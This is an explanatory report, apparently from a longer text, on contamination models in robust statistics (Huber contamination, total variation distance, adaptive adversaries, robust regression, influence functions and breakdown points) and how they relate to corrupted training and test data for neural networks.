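# Contamination models in robust statistics and the kinds of data corruption neural networks should resist

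## What it means for data to be corrupted

Robust statistics studies data that do not come exactly from the distribution an analyst has assumed. A few records may be mistakes, every record may carry a small error, or the assumed distribution may fit only roughly. Researchers work out what an analyst can still learn from such data, and with what guarantees. Machine learning raises the same problem on a larger scale, because its programs learn from examples that nobody has checked one by one and then have to work on inputs that may also be corrupted.

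Britain's National Health Service offered Liam Thorp, a healthy 32-year-old, an early Covid vaccine because its system listed his height as 6.2 centimetres instead of six foot two. According to The Independent's *Man offered vaccine after NHS error lists him as 6.2cm tall*, staff thought he had a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 28,000. His actual index was about 31, based on the height and weight in the article.

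If he is in a group with six other people, whose indices are 21, 23, 24, 26, 27 and 29, his true value of 31 gives the group a mean of 25.9 and a median, the middle value in sorted order, of 26. If 28,000 is entered instead of 31, the mean becomes 4,021, while the median is still 26. If the wrong entry had replaced the 21 instead, the median would have moved by one place, to 27.

An index of 28,000 is easy to notice, but less extreme errors can look like real values. A British doctors' practice recorded an index of 68.97 for Alex Reid, a man of 28. Its computer system flagged him as a vulnerable patient, so the practice invited him for vaccination before his age group's turn. He died of a vaccine-induced clotting disorder six weeks after his second dose. AusDoc's *GP practice error in recording a child’s weight* reports that a coroner found the recording error may have resulted in his death.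 In the group of seven, replacing the 31 with a 69 raises the mean by more than five points to 31.3, which is still believable.

### Three questions

A distribution assigns a probability to each value, or range of values, that a record can take. The clean distribution is the one the data would have had without corruption. Corruption, which statisticians often call contamination, is any process that makes the observed data differ from draws from the clean distribution. The quantity sought is some feature of the clean distribution, such as the mean body mass index in a town or the rule that connects a photograph with the thing it shows. An estimator, such as the sample mean or the sample median, is a method that turns observed data into a guess at the quantity sought.

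Whether an estimator is robust depends on what the clean data look like, what the algorithm is meant to estimate, and what kinds of contamination it must handle. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* puts these questions before any method. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that every statistical guarantee rests on assumptions, any of which may fail in real data, so there are several types of robustness, one for each type of assumption. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the method is robust to.

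Contamination models usually include a contamination fraction, written ε, which is the largest share of records, or of probability, that may be wrong. If one entry in seven is bad, ε must be at least 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Theorists often have a value around 1 per cent in mind. The analyst sets this limit in advance because the exact number of wrong records is usually unknown, and anyone who could count them exactly could probably also delete them.

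Without some assumption about the clean data, no amount of data is enough to determine the true mean. Suppose that 99 records in 100 equal 0, the rest equal 10, and up to 1 per cent of records may be corrupt. If every 10 is an error, the clean distribution always gives 0 and the true mean is 0. If nothing is corrupt, the clean distribution gives a 10 one time in a hundred and the true mean is 0.1. The observed data would look the same in both cases, so a million more records would not help to choose between them. The possible means can also be much further apart. If the odd records equal 10 million instead of 10, they are 0 and 100,000.

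*Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), notes on a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this pair of distributions, with the far value at 1/√ε, to show how much an assumption helps. If the analyst assumes that the variance of the clean data (the average squared distance from the mean) is at most 1, a clean distribution can put 1 per cent of its probability no further out than about 10, and the ambiguity in the mean shrinks to about √ε, or 0.1. If the clean data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the unavoidable error falls further, to the order of ε. If every clean record is the same number, a majority vote recovers it perfectly, but hardly anyone has data like that. *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a University of Washington course lecture, explains that assuming more structure lets the analyst recover more, but the assumption then holds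 in fewer situations.

### Outliers need not look extreme

In this report, an outlier is a record that does not come from the clean distribution. In everyday speech the word means a value that looks odd, but an outlier in the sense used here can look ordinary, and the clean distribution can produce values that look odd.

An extreme record can be correct. In 1985, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey published observations of extremely low ozone over their Halley station. An American satellite had been measuring ozone since the late 1970s, but nobody had reported the loss. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present*, the analysis software set aside readings that deviated greatly from what scientists expected, so the satellite team overlooked them. RealClimate (2017) cautions that the familiar version of this story is not all that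 factual, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration than as history. The opposite case, a wrong record that looks ordinary, is probably more common. For example, a clerk might enter 24 for somebody whose index is 31.

This makes it risky to "clean" the data first and then proceed as usual. A common rule rejects any value more than three standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). The rule keeps the 28,000 among the seven indices because that entry pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation to about 10,600, so it lies only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. A 69 elsewhere in the list would also look ordinary. Statisticians call this masking, and StatMathAppli's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) lists it among the reasons outliers can be hard to recognise without an estimator that is already somewhat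 robust. The course adds that wrongly rejected and wrongly retained records also distort the cleaned data.

According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, the American statistician John Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how sensitive some standard procedures are to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. Tukey described this sensitivity in a 1960 paper, where he argued that people will detect gross departures from the normal distribution, and that the practical concern should be those they can barely detect or cannot detect at all. Peter Huber published a mathematical theory of estimation under contamination in 1964, and he and Tukey are considered the founders of robust statistics.

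### A few records or all of them, by chance or by design

*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) distinguishes global but sparse corruption, which can change a few records by any amount, from local but dense corruption, which changes many records slightly. A typing error can cause the first, and a badly set scale can cause the second. The paper gives differently miscalibrated sensors as a source of dense errors.

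A defence against one kind of corruption may not work against the other. Adding 1 to each of the seven indices raises both the mean and the median by exactly 1, so the median no longer has an advantage. Pittas and Pensia point out that if the records have moved by at most ρ on average, the ordinary mean is off by no more than about ρ, and no estimator can guarantee an error of a smaller order, because all the records might have moved by ρ in the same direction. The mean is therefore about as good as any estimator against small shifts, even though a single wild entry can ruin it.

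Real data may well contain both kinds of corruption at once. Fast methods for high-dimensional data with a few outliers rely on the remaining records having a limited spread, and shifts that are small on average can still make that spread too large. Pittas and Pensia nevertheless proved that a large family of these methods works on data with both kinds of corruption once the user changes a single setting.

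The other distinction is between random and worst-case corruption. If a hundred people are weighed on a scale that errs by 2 kilograms, up or down at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the average weight is typically off by about 0.2 kilograms. If somebody who wants a high average chooses the direction of each error, the average is off by the full 2 kilograms, however many people are weighed. In general, independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation s shift the mean of n records by about s/√n, whereas the shift from deliberately chosen errors does not shrink as n grows.

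Random models are easier to work with, but they assume that the analyst understands the source of the errors well enough to describe it. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* considers this assumption too optimistic for some applications. Researchers therefore often reason about an adversary, an imagined opponent who places the errors where they do the most harm. A guarantee against the adversary covers every corruption within the same limit, including accidental errors. It may also be more pessimistic than necessary for accidental errors, which rarely fall in the most harmful places.

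The two distinctions are independent, so corruption can be random or deliberate whether it changes a few values a lot or many values a little. A careless typist makes a few large errors at random, while a saboteur deliberately slips a few false records into a database. Electronic noise slightly alters every pixel of a photograph, and a person can also do this deliberately, after working out which small changes will make a particular program misread the photograph.

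### From the world to a trained network

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a network that names the road sign in a photograph takes as input a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. These numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, which many designs replace with zero if it is negative. The last layer gives a probability for each possible answer, such as "stop" or "give way". Arbitrary weights give worthless answers, so fitting (or training) the network means searching for better weights.

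Fitting requires training data, here photographs that each carry a label, the name that somebody has given to the sign. It also requires a loss function, which expresses in one number how bad the network's output is for one example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01 the loss is 4.6. The computer starts from random weights, finds the average loss on a batch of examples, calculates for each weight which small change would lower that average, makes the changes, and repeats this very many times. In symbols, it looks for a function f that makes

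(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, L the loss function and n the number of examples.

The mean and the median, like a trained network's weights, can be found by minimising a loss. The mean is the number m that minimises the sum of the squared differences (xᵢ − m)², and the median minimises the sum of the absolute differences |xᵢ − m|. Under squared loss, each record pulls on m in proportion to its distance from m, so when m is near the middle of the group, the 28,000 pulls thousands of times harder than the 29, whereas under absolute loss they pull equally hard. A photograph with a wrong label also pulls on a network's weights, and its loss grows as the network becomes more confident in the right answer.

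People evaluate the fitted network on test data, which are records they kept out of the fitting. A wrong label in the test data does not change the network, but it makes the network's score inaccurate.

*Robustness and Model Mis-specification* (Steinhardt, 2021), a set of slides for a Berkeley course, shows the path of data as a chain from the world through training data, model and test data to predictions. For the road signs, we can divide this path somewhat more finely, as follows.

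| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world | A sign stands by a road | Snow covers it, or somebody puts a sticker on it |
| Recording | A camera photographs it | The lens is dirty, the picture blurs (measurement error, in the statisticians' term) |
| Labelling | A person names the sign | The person picks the wrong name |
| Assembling the training set | Staff collect and merge the files | Files go missing or appear twice, or an outsider plants false ones |
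| Fitting | A computer adjusts the weights | The assumed model cannot express the true relation, or a few bad examples dominate the loss |
| Use on new inputs | The network receives photographs without labels | Fog or noise spoils the picture, or somebody alters it to cause a mistake |

The main distinction is between corruption during fitting and corruption during use, and Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* organizes the whole subject around it. During fitting, wrong records are mixed with many sound ones, whose agreement can outweigh them, much as the median of seven values stays within the range of the six correct ones when one is wrong. In use, the network must make a prediction from a single photograph, with no majority of sound records to correct it. Any resistance must come from its existing weights or from some treatment of that photograph. A network trained on clean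 data may therefore fail on foggy photographs, and success on foggy photographs is little evidence of how the same training procedure would handle wrong labels.

### A change of population is a different problem

Take the road-sign network to another country and it may do as badly as in fog, because the signs there have other colours and other words. Yet nothing is wrong with the photographs. Vepakomma compares the average loss over the distribution D that supplied the training data with the average loss over a new distribution D′:

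E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D L(f(x), y)  against  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D′ L(f(x), y),

where E stands for the average over the distribution named beside it. The formula is the same whether D′ is a damaged version of D or simply another population. The difference lies in what stands behind the record. A foggy photograph has a clearer counterpart, the one the camera would have taken on a better day, and the right answer is the answer for that one. A sharp photograph of a foreign sign has no truer version.

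We also cannot tell the two apart by measuring how far the new data are from the old. Vepakomma gives the example of dogs photographed in a forest and dogs photographed on roads. These sets of pictures are very far apart by the usual mathematical distances, although most of the pixels that differ have nothing to do with dogs.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Steinhardt describes the Framingham risk score, a formula for the risk of heart disease that researchers derived by following 5,209 people from one Massachusetts town for ten years. The town is predominantly white, and the score predicts badly for other groups, including Hispanic patients. A method that discounts unusual records could make this worse, because it might discount the few participants who differ from the majority. Improving the score requires more data from the people doctors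 will use it to assess.

Whether data count as corrupted can depend on the purpose of the study. The Intersalt study, another of Steinhardt's examples, recruited about 200 people at each of 52 centres and found that blood pressure rose faster with age where people ate more salt. The centres for two Brazilian tribes, Papua New Guinea and Kenya lie far from the rest on the plot. Steinhardt labels them outliers, and in the everyday sense they are, but they are real populations and belong in the clean distribution if it is meant to cover all of humanity. A researcher studying how eating less salt would affect people in industrial cities has some reason to exclude them, because their lives probably differ from city life in many ways besides salt.

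## When a share of the records is wrong

A town's register records whether each adult's body mass index is 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The true share of obese adults is 30 per cent, but one record in ten may be wrong. How far the recorded share can be from the true one depends on how the errors arise. Someone may add false records, lose true ones, or replace true ones with false ones, and *Introduction to Robust Statistics* has a separate model for each case. Below, D is the clean distribution, P is the distribution of the records the analyst sees, and ε is the contamination fraction.

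### Adding, losing and replacing records

In additive contamination, the model that Huber studied in 1964 and that usually carries his name, each record comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution E with probability ε:

P = (1 − ε)D + εE.

The sum means that an event S has probability (1 − ε)D(S) + εE(S) under P. The analyst knows neither E nor which records came from it. With ε = 0.1, the register shows an obese share of 27 per cent if every false record is a "no", and 37 per cent if every false record is a "yes". The number of wrong records is random in this model. A sample of 1,000 contains about 100 of them, but could easily contain 90 or 110.

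In subtractive contamination the errors are gaps. Some event R has probability 1 − ε under D, and only the records in R reach the analyst. If L is the distribution of the lost records, then

P = (D − εL)/(1 − ε), with εL ≤ D.

The side condition means that no more records of a kind can go missing than exist. If a tenth of the adults are not weighed and all of them are obese, the register shows 20 obese adults out of 90, or 22 per cent. If none of them is obese, it shows 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent. Missing records usually do less harm than added ones. One false record can move a sample mean by any amount, whereas losing one true record moves it far only if that record was extreme.

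General contamination combines the two. The adversary removes probability ε from the clean distribution and puts the same amount wherever it likes:

P = D − εL + εE, again with εL ≤ D.

The register can now show anything from 20 to 40 per cent.

### Total variation distance

General contamination has a second description, which is often easier to work with. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

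d(D, P) = max over S of |D(S) − P(S)|.

Suppose the register has three classes instead of two.

| | Under 25 | 25 to 30 | 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean distribution D | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Observed distribution P | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Common part (the smaller of the two) | 35% | 25% | 30% |

D and P differ most on the event "30 or more", where the gap is 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.1. Halving the sum of the differences across all the classes (5, 5 and 10 points) gives the same number.

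The distance can also be defined through a coupling, which is a way of drawing two records together, A from D and B from P, so that each taken alone has the right distribution. The two draws may depend on each other in any way at all. Total variation distance is the least probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve:

d(D, P) = min over couplings of Pr[A ≠ B].

*Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025), a University of Washington lecture from the same course, proves this by building the best coupling, as the table shows. The common part adds up to 90 per cent. With probability 0.9, the coupling draws one value from the common part and uses it for both A and B. With probability 0.1, it draws A from what is left of D (half of it "under 25", half "25 to 30") and B from what is left of P (all of it "30 or more"). A then has distribution D, B has distribution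 P, and the two disagree 10 per cent of the time. No coupling can make them disagree less often, because B must land in "30 or more" 10 percentage points more often than A, and the two differ whenever only B lands there.

An adversary can use this coupling to contaminate the data by drawing a clean record A and replacing it with B in the tenth of cases where the two disagree. What is left of D serves as L, and what is left of P serves as E. An adversary can therefore reach every distribution within distance ε of D. (If it needs less than its full allowance, it can remove some more probability and put it back.) Conversely, the formula for general contamination gives P(S) − D(S) = ε(E(S) − L(S)), which lies between −ε and ε for every event S. So general contamination is equivalent to the condition d(D, P) ≤ ε. This condition doesn't require an adversary, and it also covers an analyst whose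 assumed model is slightly off. Additive and subtractive contamination at level ε are special cases, since they also keep P within distance ε of D.

### When two clean distributions look the same

Suppose an adversary could turn either of two clean distributions, D₁ and D₂, into the same observed distribution P. Then, as in the earlier example of the 0s and 10s, the analyst cannot determine whether the clean distribution was D₁ or D₂, however much data they collect. Most impossibility results in robust statistics rely on this argument. The remaining question is how close D₁ and D₂ must be for a common P to exist.

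Let δ be the total variation distance between them. As in the table, each distribution splits into a common part C and an excess of its own:

D₁ = (1 − δ)C + δG₁ and D₂ = (1 − δ)C + δG₂.

With general contamination, the adversary aims for the midpoint (D₁ + D₂)/2, which keeps half of each excess. The midpoint is δ/2 away from each distribution, so the adversary can reach it whenever δ ≤ 2ε.

With additive contamination, the adversary cannot take an excess away, so it adds the one that is missing. Starting from D₁ it adds G₂, starting from D₂ it adds G₁, and both routes lead to

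P = ((1 − δ)C + δG₁ + δG₂)/(1 + δ).

The added share is δ/(1 + δ), which is at most ε exactly when δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

With subtractive contamination, the adversary deletes the excess and leaves C. That means deleting a share δ, so it needs δ ≤ ε.

The table below gives the three thresholds for ε = 0.1. The last two columns use the register example again, where the distance between two distributions is the difference between their obesity rates.

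| Contamination | Indistinguishable up to | For ε = 0.1 | Two true shares | Share the register shows in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2ε | 0.2 | 30% and 50% | 40% |
| Additive | ε/(1 − ε) | 0.111 | 30% and 41.1% | 37% |
| Subtractive | ε | 0.1 | 30% and 40% | 33.3% |

The textbook describes these thresholds as essentially tight, and the register shows why. An adversary with general contamination could lower a true share of 52 per cent only to 42 per cent, and raise a true share of 30 per cent only to 40 per cent. With enough records, an analyst could tell these two cases apart.

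Once ε reaches 1/2, an adversary using general or additive contamination can make any two distributions look alike, because the thresholds for both models reach 1, the largest possible total variation distance. Under subtractive contamination, some distributions can still be told apart even with half of the records missing. For example, a true share of 30 per cent can appear as at most 60 per cent, and a true share of 90 per cent as at least 80 per cent.

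Data can still be useful when most of the records are false. Bahng and Zhang describe list-decodable estimation, in which the analyst gives a short list of candidate means and guarantees only that one of them is close to the true mean. A list of on the order of 1/(1 − ε) candidates is enough, and a single record known to be clean can be enough to pick the right one.

For continuous data, the thresholds limit how precise an estimate can be. By a formula in the Washington lecture, two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart have a total variation distance of only about 0.04. General contamination of 2 per cent is enough to hide this difference, so no estimator can locate the mean more finely than 0.1.

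### An adversary who sees the sample

So far the adversary has been oblivious, meaning that it must choose P in advance, and the analyst then receives independent draws from P. An adaptive adversary looks at the data first. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects n clean records drawn from D and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary records. The analyst receives the resulting n records without knowing which ones have changed. Bahng and Zhang also let the adversary know the analyst's algorithm and give it unlimited computing power, which makes the model a natural one for data poisoning. The weaker models have adaptive versions too, in which an adversary who has seen the sample may only add records or may only delete them.

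Strong contamination is at least as hard to withstand as general contamination, apart from a small adjustment to ε. Suppose we draw n pairs (A, B) from the coupling of D and P in which A and B differ least often. The B's are independent draws from P, and they are also what we get by changing some records in the clean sample of A's. The number of changed records is random and averages at most εn. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 1,100 in fewer than one in a thousand samples. A method that tolerates strong contamination of 11 per cent will therefore almost always tolerate general contamination of 10 per cent.

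An adaptive adversary, which sees the sample before corrupting it, can corrupt it in ways that an oblivious adversary cannot. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give an example with a fair coin and ε = 1/2. The adaptive adversary looks at the tosses and changes all the rarer results to match the rest, picking a side at random if there is a tie. The analyst sees all heads half of the time and all tails the other half. An oblivious adversary must fix one distribution in advance. If heads has probability q under that distribution, two independent tosses are both heads with probability q² and both tails with probability (1 − q)², and these cannot both be 1/2.

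An adversary who sees the sample can also destroy evidence that is rare in it. For example, an analyst can estimate how many numbered tickets are in a drum by drawing them one at a time, putting each one back, and counting the repeats. With a million tickets, 5,000 draws give about 12 repeats, and a smaller drum would give more. An adaptive adversary, who may delete 1 per cent of the draws after seeing them, can delete 50, which is more than enough to remove every repeat and make the drum look limitless. An oblivious adversary has to choose which 1 per cent of the tickets to suppress before the draws, and the remaining tickets repeat about as often as before. To overcome the adaptive adversary, the analyst needs more repeats than the adversary can delete, which takes more than about 20,000 draws here.

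Blanc and Valiant proved that this gap grows with the number of tickets in the drum. If the drum holds at most m tickets, estimating their number to within a constant factor takes roughly √m draws against the oblivious adversary and roughly m against the adaptive one.

### Subsampling as a defence

Blanc and Valiant's main theorem shows that collecting more data can always neutralise the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the records before corrupting them, as long as each record has only finitely many possible corrupted versions. The analyst collects m records, more than the n that the algorithm needs, lets the adversary see all m before corrupting any, and then runs the algorithm on n of them chosen at random. The adversary does not know which records will be chosen, so it cannot tailor its changes to them.

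To state the result exactly, take any yes-or-no question about the algorithm's output, such as whether the estimate is off by more than 1. Each adversary can push the probability of a "yes" up to some maximum. The theorem guarantees that the maximum for the adaptive adversary, with subsampling, differs by at most τ from the maximum for the oblivious adversary against the original algorithm, provided that m is of the order

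n⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴.

Here d is the largest number of values that the adversary can give to any one record, counting the value it already has. (Blanc and Valiant write ε for τ and η for the contamination fraction.) For deletions d is 2, because each record is either kept or deleted. For measurements d can be very large, but only its logarithm matters.

The easy half of the proof shows that an adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one, much as in the argument with coupled pairs above. The coin example shows why the converse is harder and how to overcome the difficulty. No single oblivious adversary produces "all heads or all tails", but one that tosses a coin beforehand and then commits to heads only or tails only reproduces it exactly. Blanc and Valiant show that something similar works for every adaptive adversary once the analyst subsamples. Fixing the values of a modest number of randomly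 chosen records makes the remaining records in a random subsample nearly independent, with a distribution close to one that an oblivious adversary could have chosen. The adaptive adversary therefore has nearly the same effect as an oblivious one that picks its strategy at random, and picking at random gives no advantage over the best fixed strategy.

With n = 100, τ = 0.1 and d = 2, the formula gives nearly 500 billion records, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The result is better read as a statement about what is possible than as a recommendation for sample sizes, although the authors do suggest subsampling to practitioners who are unsure which model fits their data. In the drum problem, the necessary sample grows from about n to about n², so no general theorem could have an exponent below 2. These results leave open whether the exponent can be reduced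 from 4 to 2.

Blanc and Valiant also cite a problem that can be solved with finitely many records if the additions are oblivious, but not with any number of records if they are adaptive. This does not contradict the theorem, because the records in that problem can take infinitely many values. The theorem also implies that hiding a dataset from a saboteur protects it less than one might expect, because randomly subsampling a larger public dataset gives nearly the same guarantee.

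### Deciding between two known distributions

A narrower problem allows sharper comparisons. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, consider an analyst who knows that the clean distribution is either p or q and must decide which. They count how many records the analyst needs for the probabilities of the two possible mistakes to add up to at most 1/10 in the worst case.

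With clean data, the best test divides each record's probability under p by its probability under q and multiplies the resulting ratios. One false record that is almost impossible under q can then make the test choose p. Huber's solution, published in 1965, was to clip the ratios, replacing any above an upper limit with that limit and any below a lower limit with the lower one. With the right limits, no other test does better against additive or general contamination. Vallinayagam and colleagues worked out the corresponding test for subtractive contamination, which apparently nobody had done in the sixty years since Huber's paper.

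They then compared the models and found that, up to constant factors, general contamination at level ε requires at least as many records as additive contamination at ε and at most as many as additive contamination at 2ε. Letting the adversary see the sample matters even less, because the number of records needed then lies, again up to constant factors, between the numbers for oblivious contamination at levels slightly below and slightly above ε. For this problem, the choice of model therefore makes little difference beyond rescaling ε.

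For some pairs p and q, even with only three possible values per record, a tiny relative increase in ε raises the required number of records from some n to a higher power of n. An analyst who sets ε slightly too high may therefore collect far more data than necessary. Setting it slightly too low can be worse. For some pairs, the test designed for the lower value does little better than a coin toss, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1. Since ε is usually a guess, this is a reason to guess high. The problem disappears when ε is small compared with the squared Hellinger distance between p and q (another measure of how far apart two distributions are), because contamination then changes the required number of records by no more than a constant factor.

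### One model under several names

The names of these models vary between texts. Most authors reserve "Huber contamination" for the additive mixture (1 − ε)D + εE, but Bahng and Zhang introduce strong contamination as "also known as Huber contamination". A guarantee for the mixture does not automatically hold against an adversary who sees the sample and can delete from it, so it is worth checking which definition a theorem uses. The meaning of ε can also vary. Vallinayagam and colleagues define subtractive contamination so that the adversary removes a share ε/(1 + ε) of the clean distribution instead of ε, so their threshold for ε = 0.1 is 0.091 instead of 0.1.

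Learning theory, which studies how many examples a program needs to learn a rule, developed similar models under other names. With malicious noise, examples arrive one at a time, and with probability ε the adversary supplies an arbitrary one, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. This makes the adversary partly adaptive, and Blanc and Valiant show that the model is equivalent to additive contamination in the same sense as before. Nasty noise is strong contamination applied to labelled examples. The adversary sees the whole sample and may change both the input and the label in up to a share ε of it. In agnostic learning, only the labels can be wrong. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that an agnostic learner also has a different aim, since it tries to fit all of the data as well as possible, whereas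 a robust method tries to fit only the clean part.

### When only the responses are wrong

In regression each record pairs some input variables, which statisticians call covariates, with a response. The analyst wants the coefficients β in

y = x·β + noise,

where x holds p covariates and the noise has standard deviation σ. A doctor might predict blood pressure from age, weight and salt intake, for example. If whole records may be wrong, as in Huber's model, the smallest error in β that an analyst can guarantee is of the order σ(√(p/n) + ε) when the covariates follow a standard normal distribution. The first term shrinks as the number of records n grows, but the second does not, so the estimate is not consistent, meaning that its error does not tend to zero.

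Often the covariates are reliable and only the responses may be wrong. The mildest model of this kind assumes that the errors in the responses are independent of the covariates. Suppose there are 100 points with one covariate and no ordinary noise. Thirty lie exactly on a line through the origin with slope β, and the other 70 have wrong responses. If somebody has added 5 to each of the 70, they lie on a parallel line, which has the same slope. If the errors are scattered, hardly any of the 70 will lie on another line through the origin. In both cases the analyst can recover β although most of the responses are wrong. An adversary who could see the covariates would instead place the 70 points on a line through the origin with a different slope, and the analyst would have every reason to think that line was the true one.

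*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies how much data is needed to find the regression coefficients β exactly when a share α of the responses is exactly right. With p covariates, on the order of p/α records are enough, but the best known fast algorithms need on the order of p/α². For 100 covariates and one correct response in ten, that means 1,000 and 10,000 records respectively, ignoring constant factors.

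The paper gives evidence that the factor 1/α² is unavoidable for fast methods that are statistical query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data instead of individual records. This class includes many standard methods but not all, so a fast algorithm of another type might still avoid the factor. When the correct responses also carry ordinary noise, the factor applies to every method, fast or slow. In that case, if 70 per cent of the responses are wrong, an analyst needs about eleven times as many records as with clean data.

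Errors that ignore the covariates are a strong assumption. A clerk may well make more mistakes with unusual patients. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, therefore let the wrong responses depend on the covariates in any way, while each response still has the same probability ε of being wrong. (They call this contamination "adaptive", although the adversary does not see the whole sample.) The smallest possible error is now of the order

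σ(√(p/n) + ε/√(ln(nε²/p + e))),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.72. The second term does tend to zero, so consistent estimation is possible even if a fixed share of the responses is wrong. It does so extremely slowly. With ε = 0.1 and a million records per covariate, it is about 0.033σ, compared with 0.1σ when whole records may be wrong. Ten thousand times as much data would reduce it only to about 0.023σ.

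Unusually for robust statistics, the method behind this result relies on the most extreme covariates instead of trimming them. With a single covariate, the analyst discards records with x close to zero and fits a line to the rest by minimising the sum of absolute errors. An error of a given size in the response tilts the line less when x is far from zero, because the same vertical shift is spread over a greater horizontal distance. Keeping only the records with x furthest from zero therefore reduces the effect of contamination, but it also leaves less data, and the best cut-off balances the two.

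The method works because wrong responses are no more common at large x than elsewhere. An adversary who could choose which records to corrupt might corrupt only those with large x. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the error again cannot fall below the order of σε in a related model, which allows arbitrary changes to a limited number of responses. Their result for the milder model also contradicts an earlier published proof that reliable covariates bring no improvement, and they conclude that the proof is incorrect.

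The optimal method has to search for extreme values in every possible direction, which takes far too long when there are many covariates. The same paper shows that any statistical query algorithm that improves on σε needs either exponentially many queries or a query of exponentially fine accuracy, which corresponds to exponentially many records. Methods based on low-degree polynomials face a similar barrier. Unless someone finds a very different kind of algorithm, an analyst with many reliable covariates and limited computing power can do no better, up to constant factors, than one whose covariates may also be wrong.

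## How far wrong records can move an estimate

The thresholds for indistinguishable distributions limit every estimator. An analyst using a particular estimator, such as the mean or the median, also needs to know how far a given amount of contamination can move its estimate. Classical robust statistics measures this in three ways. The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination, the maximum bias is the largest shift a given amount can cause, and the breakdown point is the smallest amount that can make the estimate worthless.

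One example can serve for all of them. The clean data follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but 5 per cent of the observed records are wrong and equal 20. The sample is so large that chance plays no part. The mean is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. Half of the records lie below the median b, and all of those are clean, so

0.95 Φ(b) = 0.5,

where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal value lies below b. This gives b ≈ 0.066. The same wrong records do about fifteen times as much harm to the mean as to the median.

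### Influence, bias and breakdown

To find the influence function of an estimator T, mix the clean distribution D with a tiny probability t of the value x, and divide the change in the estimate by t:

IF(x) = lim (T((1 − t)D + tδₓ) − T(D))/t as t → 0,

where δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. For the mean, the result is x − μ, where μ is the true mean, so a record's influence grows without limit as it moves away. For the median m, the influence is 1/(2f(m)) for every x above m and −1/(2f(m)) for every x below it, where f(m) is the density of the clean data at the median. The density matters because the median has to pass a share t/2 of the records to restore the balance, and it travels further where records are sparse. For standard normal data the influence is 1.25 or −1.25.

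The error is approximately the influence multiplied by the contamination fraction. For the mean, this gives 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, which is exact. For the median, it gives 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.063, slightly below the true error of 0.066.

The influence function also gives an estimator's precision on clean data. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is the average squared influence divided by the number of records n. On clean normal data with variance 1, this is 1/n for the mean and 1.57/n for the median, so the median is more robust but needs 57 per cent more records to be as precise as the mean.

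The maximum bias is the largest error that a contamination fraction ε can cause in an unlimited sample. For the mean it is infinite for any ε above zero. For the median, the worst an adversary can do by adding records is to put them all on one side, and solving (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2 gives

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The median in the example does not depend on how far out the wrong records lie. It would still be 0.066 if they equalled 20 million, or only 0.1.

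| Contamination fraction | Maximum bias of the median | Prediction from the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |

Loh's summer school slides, *Robust statistics* (2023), reproduce a classic textbook's rule of thumb that the prediction is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, these limits are 12.5 and 25 per cent.

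An adversary that can replace records, not just add them, can remove clean records from one side and put wrong ones on the other. With 5 per cent of records replaced, the median's error rises to Φ⁻¹(0.55), or 0.126. In a finite sample, sampling error adds to this. A bound from the introductory University of Washington lecture implies that when 5 per cent of 5,000 records are false additions, the median misses the true mean by more than 0.2 in fewer than one sample in 2,000.

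Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave it a simpler form for finite samples. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it as the smallest share of the records that someone must alter to move the estimate as far as they like. For the mean of n records it is 1/n, because altering one record is enough. For the median of seven records it is 4/7, and in large samples it approaches 1/2. Other texts, including Loh's slides, use the largest share of altered records that an estimator can tolerate, which for seven records is 0 for the mean and 3/7 for the median.

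A high breakdown point does not guarantee a good estimate. The median has not broken down at 40 per cent contamination, but its error can be nearly one standard deviation. An analyst who expects 1 per cent of records to be bad may reasonably prefer an estimator that tolerates less contamination but is more precise.

### Huber's compromise

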